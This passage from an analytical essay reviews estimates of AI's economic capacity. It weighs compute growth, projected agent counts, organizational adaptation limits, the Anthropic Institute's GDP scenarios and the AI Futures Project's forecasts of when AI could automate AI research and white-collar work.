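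Demand for tokens also appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla). *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 14-fold yearly growth in tokens that Exponential View reported can't continue for long if capacity grows less than fivefold a year. A shortage would raise prices and make some tasks no longer worth giving to AI, which would lower *v* in the capacity formula even though the models were as good as before.

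*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projects how many AI agents could run at once on the chips that manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. It estimates the number of chips from projected shipments of the memory they need, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 full-time employees. With the most capable models, the chips could supply the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, they could run about 1.9 billion agents and supply the hours of 8 billion full-time workers.

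These are hours of running time, and an hour of an agent's time may produce more or less than an hour of a person's. Companies also need chips for training and research. If only 20% of the chips ran agents for paying customers, the share Li and Bye assume when they estimate revenue, the top models would supply 28 to 140 million workers. The size of the American knowledge workforce falls within that range. Delays in building data centers could push the date back.

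### How fast organizations can change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that organizations and people will change more slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. Their essay announces a new research organization, STABL, that will study the obstacles to that change.

Medicine is their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Someone who counted only the tasks AI can do in a laboratory would expect new medicines much too soon. Unlike many skeptics, Kapoor and his coauthors also ask whether trials could be faster, for example by replacing some tests with computer simulations.

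Most of this concerns use, but some of it affects capacity too. Davidson's definition gives organizations a year to adapt. A firm can reorganize its invoicing in that time, but it can't rewrite the rules for drug trials, so work that depends on new rules doesn't count, even if a model could do it today. Exposure ratings and tests mostly ignore this condition and so overstate capacity, while field experiments understate it because most leave the organization as it is.

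Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. If the gap is real, a success rate from a test with clear answers shouldn't be used as *q* for all exposed work. The essay mostly argues for its position rather than testing it, though, and it doesn't estimate how many years the organizational limits add.

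### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In a paper published by the AI company Anthropic's institute in September 2026, Korinek and colleagues put the same kinds of evidence into a full model of the American economy. They multiply the share of tasks AI affects by how often people use AI when they do those tasks, and then apply a productivity gain.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
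|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP compared with no AI | – | 0.7% higher | 3.1% higher | 13.4% higher |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |

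GDP rises more than TFP because companies invest in more capital to do the work that AI takes over.

Only the starting values are based on evidence. The 14% is observed exposure, averaged over all occupations. The 10% is adjusted down from the 18% of firms that used AI in Census Bureau surveys, because those firms use it for few of their tasks. The productivity gain draws on field trials. In logarithms, it is about a quarter of the gain Anthropic estimated from conversations with Claude. The paper assumes the values for 2030 and assigns no probabilities to the scenarios.

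The paper's starting point of 1.4% looks low to me. In Bick and colleagues' survey, the work that people did with AI in mid-2025 would have taken 7.5% of all working hours without it. That is about five times the paper's figure for a year later, and more than its modest scenario assumes for 2030. Workers may exaggerate, and the survey counts an hour as assisted even when AI did little. But Anthropic's records omit every other company's products, and Korinek and colleagues call the 14% conservative. If the true share is even half the survey's figure, the modest scenario assumes less AI use than there is now.

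In a survey, 10,980 American adults also gave their own estimates of the inputs. The median answers imply that AI will affect 44% of tasks by 2030 and that people will use it for 40% of the work it can do, which puts the result close to the substantial scenario. But respondents disagreed about how much time AI would save. About 30% thought it wouldn't make even a suitable task any faster, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time.

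### A forecast from one company's research

The AI Futures Project uses evidence from AI companies to forecast when AI will take over AI research. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) combined three ways of forecasting when AI would replace a leading company's programmers, based on METR's time horizons, AI revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. They preferred the last method.

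Their simple version assumes that the speedup minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. If programmers now work *u* times as fast with AI, the doubling time is *D* months, and AI can replace them at a speedup of *U*, the wait in months is

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{U - 1}{u - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a speedup of 2 now, a speedup of 20 at the threshold, and a doubling time of 5 months. They give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. A present speedup of 1.2, the higher of the two results from METR's second trial, would move the date to about May 2029. Keeping the present speedup at 2 but raising the doubling time to 10 months would move it to early 2030. The present speedup is uncertain because the trial's results are far below the average answer of 4 in a survey of Anthropic staff.

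By November the group had moved its forecasts to much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute the change mainly to an estimate by METR that Anthropic is advancing AI about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given that speedup less than a 4% chance.

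All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

That is a large change to base mainly on one report. METR said that 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate wouldn't be surprising. If 80% of a doubling is 1.7, then 80% of a 1.3-fold increase is only about 1.2, the value Lifland and colleagues use for May in one version of their model. So the low end of METR's range would mean that AI had hardly sped up research any further in six months. But other evidence also points to early dates. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027, and extrapolating what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.

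Extending an estimate from AI research to all white-collar work requires a further step. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, and the chasm that Kapoor and his coauthors describe would make the difference larger. The forecasters answer that AIs doing research around the clock would soon find ways to automate everything else.

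In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI research makes people more productive but doesn't itself automate more tasks. Even in their extreme scenario, AI can do only about 80% of the work in cognitive occupations by 2030, and people use it for 60% of that work. Lifland and colleagues think there is about a 50% chance that AI will be able to do all the work in cognitive occupations by 2028.
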